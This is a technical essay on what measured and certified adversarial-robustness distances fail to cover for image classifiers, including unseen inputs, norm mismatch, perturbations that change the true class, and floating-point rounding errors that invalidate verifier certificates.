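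The gap between attack results and certified bounds is widest for the networks that do best under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than three times the certified 22.40% in the fourth row. These figures come from different networks and different years, so the difference doesn't show how much AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy. For the stronger network, 75.28% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and there is no comparable certified lower bound.

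## What neither a measured nor a certified distance covers

Even if better attacks and verifiers gave the exact d(x) for every test image, we still wouldn't know how close the boundary is to new inputs, how the classifier responds to changes that the norm measures badly, or whether the deployed program gives the same answers as the network analyzed in the proof. A large distance can even be a fault if the true class changes before the classifier's answer does.

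### From test inputs to new ones

An exact distance at x covers only inputs very close to x. If x′ has the same correct class and is s away from x, then d(x′) is at least d(x) − s. For the ellipse from earlier sections, the distance of 0.721 at (1.2, 0) guarantees a distance of at least 0.021 at (1.9, 0), where the true distance is 0.1. Two photographs of different dogs usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so a typical distance at one photograph guarantees nothing about the other.

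The mean distance over the test inputs doesn't show how many of them lie close to the boundary. For example, two classifiers both have a mean distance of 0.5 if the first has every input at 0.5 and the second has 90% of its inputs at 0.55 and 10% at 0.05. An attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can't fool the first classifier but can fool the second on 10% of its inputs.

Even the full list of distances describes only a sample. Suppose none of 1,000 independent test inputs has a distance below r. If a share p of all inputs had distances below r, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.3% of all inputs could therefore still have distances below r. Lowering this limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 test inputs, none with a distance below r.

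Estimating a failure rate that isn't zero can take many more inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. Guaranteeing an estimate to within 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 205,000. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the record robust accuracy of 75.28% has a sampling error of about 0.8 points either way, in addition to any error from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

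These calculations apply only to new inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, using two methods of generating curves. One network misclassified 1.05% of new curves from the method it was trained on and 2.41% from the other. With 98,304 test images, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The error rate of the network trained on the other method's curves hardly changed. An attacker who can choose the input can pick one that is already near the boundary, which makes this case even harder.

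Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study the whole population of inputs instead of a sample. Their boundary susceptibility probability, B_r, is the share of all inputs for which an L2 change of at most r can alter the classifier's answer. Let E₀ be the classifier's ordinary error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve, and let E_r be its error rate under attack minus that same lowest rate. They prove that

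½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r.

For example, if a classifier's ordinary error rate is 2 points above the minimum and 10% of inputs lie within r of its boundary, its error rate under attack is between 6 and 12 points above the minimum. This holds for every classifier and every distribution of inputs.

Part of this trade-off can remain even for a designer who knows the distribution exactly. Where the more likely class switches back and forth over short distances, a classifier can follow the switches, which puts many inputs close to a boundary, or ignore them, which causes ordinary mistakes. The most accurate classifier may therefore not be the most robust. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, requiring the best rate of ordinary accuracy raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. This factor grows slowly, since n^(1/24)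 is only about 1.8 for a million examples. Their rates assume that the data fill the whole input space, which photographs don't, so they are more useful for explaining the trade-off than for predicting its size in an image network.

One way to handle unseen inputs is to check each one as it arrives. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) allows a network to refuse to answer, and requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer unless the network refuses at least one of them. The Lipschitz check from the previous section meets this requirement if the constant holds everywhere. The check needs no sampling, but a network that refused every input would also meet the requirement, so the share of inputs it answers correctly matters too.

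### Other norms and other kinds of change

A proof for L-infinity changes up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 covers every L2 change only up to a length of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, because an L2 change can fall entirely on one value. The proof also covers some much larger L2 changes. If all 3,072 values of an image change by 8/255, the L2 length is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. Converting an L2 proof to L-infinity also gives a much weaker guarantee, as the previous section showed.

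Measurements in one norm don't convert to another by a fixed factor either. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 0.51. A network that filtered its input classified 1.0% of images correctly under the L-infinity attack and 11.9% under the L2 attack. With random noise added, the figures were 36.5% and 58.5%. The noise may have weakened both attacks, so the true accuracies with noise could be lower.

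Many harmless changes are large in every norm. Moving a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, one pixel to the right on a black background turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The L-infinity size of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 length is √40 ≈ 6.3. People would still read the same digit, but the MNIST tests in the earlier sections allowed L-infinity changes of at most 0.4 and L2 changes of about 1.5.

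Rotation, blur, a new camera and different weather also change many pixels at once. A certificate covers such a change only if the pixel differences are small enough. Adversarial training may not help much here, because Stalder and colleagues note that it can fail against kinds of perturbation that were absent from training, and sometimes makes the network more vulnerable to them.

### When the true class changes first

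Work on adversarial examples usually assumes that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. If it doesn't, a classifier with a large d(x) keeps predicting the old class when that class is no longer correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that change the true class of MNIST digits. For each test digit, they slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest one, and changed the test digit towards it within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

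They then asked 40 people to label the results and counted how often at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, this happened for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.3, it happened for 21% and 26%. When the attack could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded for 55% of the images, changing about 26 pixels on average.

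The next table covers only automatic examples that people saw as a new digit. It shows how often each network agreed with them.

| Network | Few pixels changed | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2, 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

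The standard network did best in every column. The column for 0.3 represents only about 21 images, and some of the changes go beyond what a defence was meant to resist. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with different perturbation sizes, and those trained with larger perturbations agreed with people less often.

Certified networks have the same problem. One has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples with changes of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network keeps its answer, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

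These images also weaken the case for very large distances on MNIST. A change of 0.3 can turn one recognisable digit into another, and the distances for two such images can't both exceed 0.15, even though the spacing of the training images allows distances of up to 0.369, as explained in the section on training. The problem doesn't show up in MNIST's training or test set because both contain neat, centred digits and few of the ambiguous shapes between them.

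A network can be accurate on the test set and still give the same output after a change that alters the true class. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and in nearly all the collected data it has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on this data and resists every L-infinity change below 1. But a change of just over ½ to the first number can alter the true class while the classifier's output stays the same.

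The usual limits for photographs are smaller, so this is less of a concern at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255, the limit Ding and colleagues set for MMA training, can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length was barely visible. No single L2 limit can allow the noise and exclude the replacement. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem. But with such a distance, the nearest labelled image would always give the right class, so finding one is as hard as the classification task itself.

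A short distance isn't always a fault, because the true boundary may be just as close, and a person might then make the same mistake. Kindermans and Staats tested this with curves labelled by whether they cross themselves, which a computer can work out. They changed the numbers that generate each curve and recorded how large a change altered the true label. This gives an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary, measured in those numbers rather than in pixels. About 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves.

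Adversarial L2 changes of 0.15 in pixel space, which were very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and they worked on easy curves as well as hard ones. When the attack could change only the numbers that define the curve, so that the result was always a valid drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the mistakes were closer to the true boundary. Training with random pixel noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and the rest were mainly on hard curves.

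This suggests judging d(x) against the distance to the true boundary instead of maximizing d(x). But nobody can compute the true boundary for photographs. The curve experiment also used 66 million correctly labelled training images, and Kindermans and Staats found that good results became harder to get as the number of dimensions grew.

### Rounding and the deployed program

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so its logits depend slightly on the precision and the order of the additions. If the lowest logit margin in the certified region is barely above zero, rounding can change the label.

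Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error could invalidate the results of Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, found the perturbation that came closest to changing the label, and added tiny random changes. They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

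Rounding in the certifier's calculation can make the certified distance too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show this even for linear classifiers, where the distance has an exact formula. With 100 inputs and random weights, they found an adversarial example within the computed distance about half the time. Some of these examples came from rounding in the length of the perturbation. When they counted only perturbations whose true length was certainly within the computed distance, the rate fell to about 5%.

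The excess is often tiny, in one case only in the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin is still not a sound fix, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation. Jin and colleagues built an extreme linear example in which the error reached about 1,000. They instead use interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, always rounds them outwards, and reports the lower limit of the distance. This stopped all their attacks on the random linear classifiers.

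A distance that is correct for the ideal network may not hold for the program that runs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like the one above inside an MNIST network, so that the result of the sum switched the network's behaviour. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on the same graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the four types of hidden behaviour.

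Ordinary networks are much less affected than these sabotaged ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates on three normally trained 32-bit networks, but only at L2 distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for any certified test image. Murray then magnified the rounding errors by adding a huge constant to the last hidden layer of each network and cancelling it in the next. The CIFAR-10 network lost less than two points of accuracy, but 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%, became false. Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly when the network comes from an untrusted source or the arithmetic is very coarse.

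Murray's repair requires the logit margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz limit plus a bound on how far rounding can move the logits at any point within ε of the input. On MNIST, this lowered the share of test images that were both correct and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 27.52%. With 64-bit networks, the repair did not lower the share. The repair assumes standard rounding, so it doesn't yet cover some specialised hardware, and it certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

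Another option is to verify the program's code directly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems based on neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which restrict values to fixed steps so that rounding differences can't build up. They also ask that verifiers specify which implementations their results cover. Szász and colleagues expect a practical guarantee to need a fixed precision and a known order of operations.

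### What a clearly stated distance can still do

Despite these limits, one successful change within a given size disproves a developer's claim that a program resists every change up to that size on an image. If the deployed program itself makes the mistake, the attacker only has to measure the change reliably, without assuming anything about other images or exact arithmetic.

Comparing two networks also remains useful when both are tested with the same norm and the same kind of image. Someone choosing between them can then ask whether the changes they expect look like the ones in the test.

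In some applications, the task determines which norm and perturbation size matter. Suppose a classifier reads ten sensors on a machine, each accurate to within 0.1 units. Measurement error can move every reading by up to 0.1 without any change in the machine's true state, so the possible errors form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. If a certificate that accounts for rounding covers this radius at the current set of readings, measurement error can't have changed the classifier's answer. The program can check this for every new set of readings instead of relying on distances at earlier test points.
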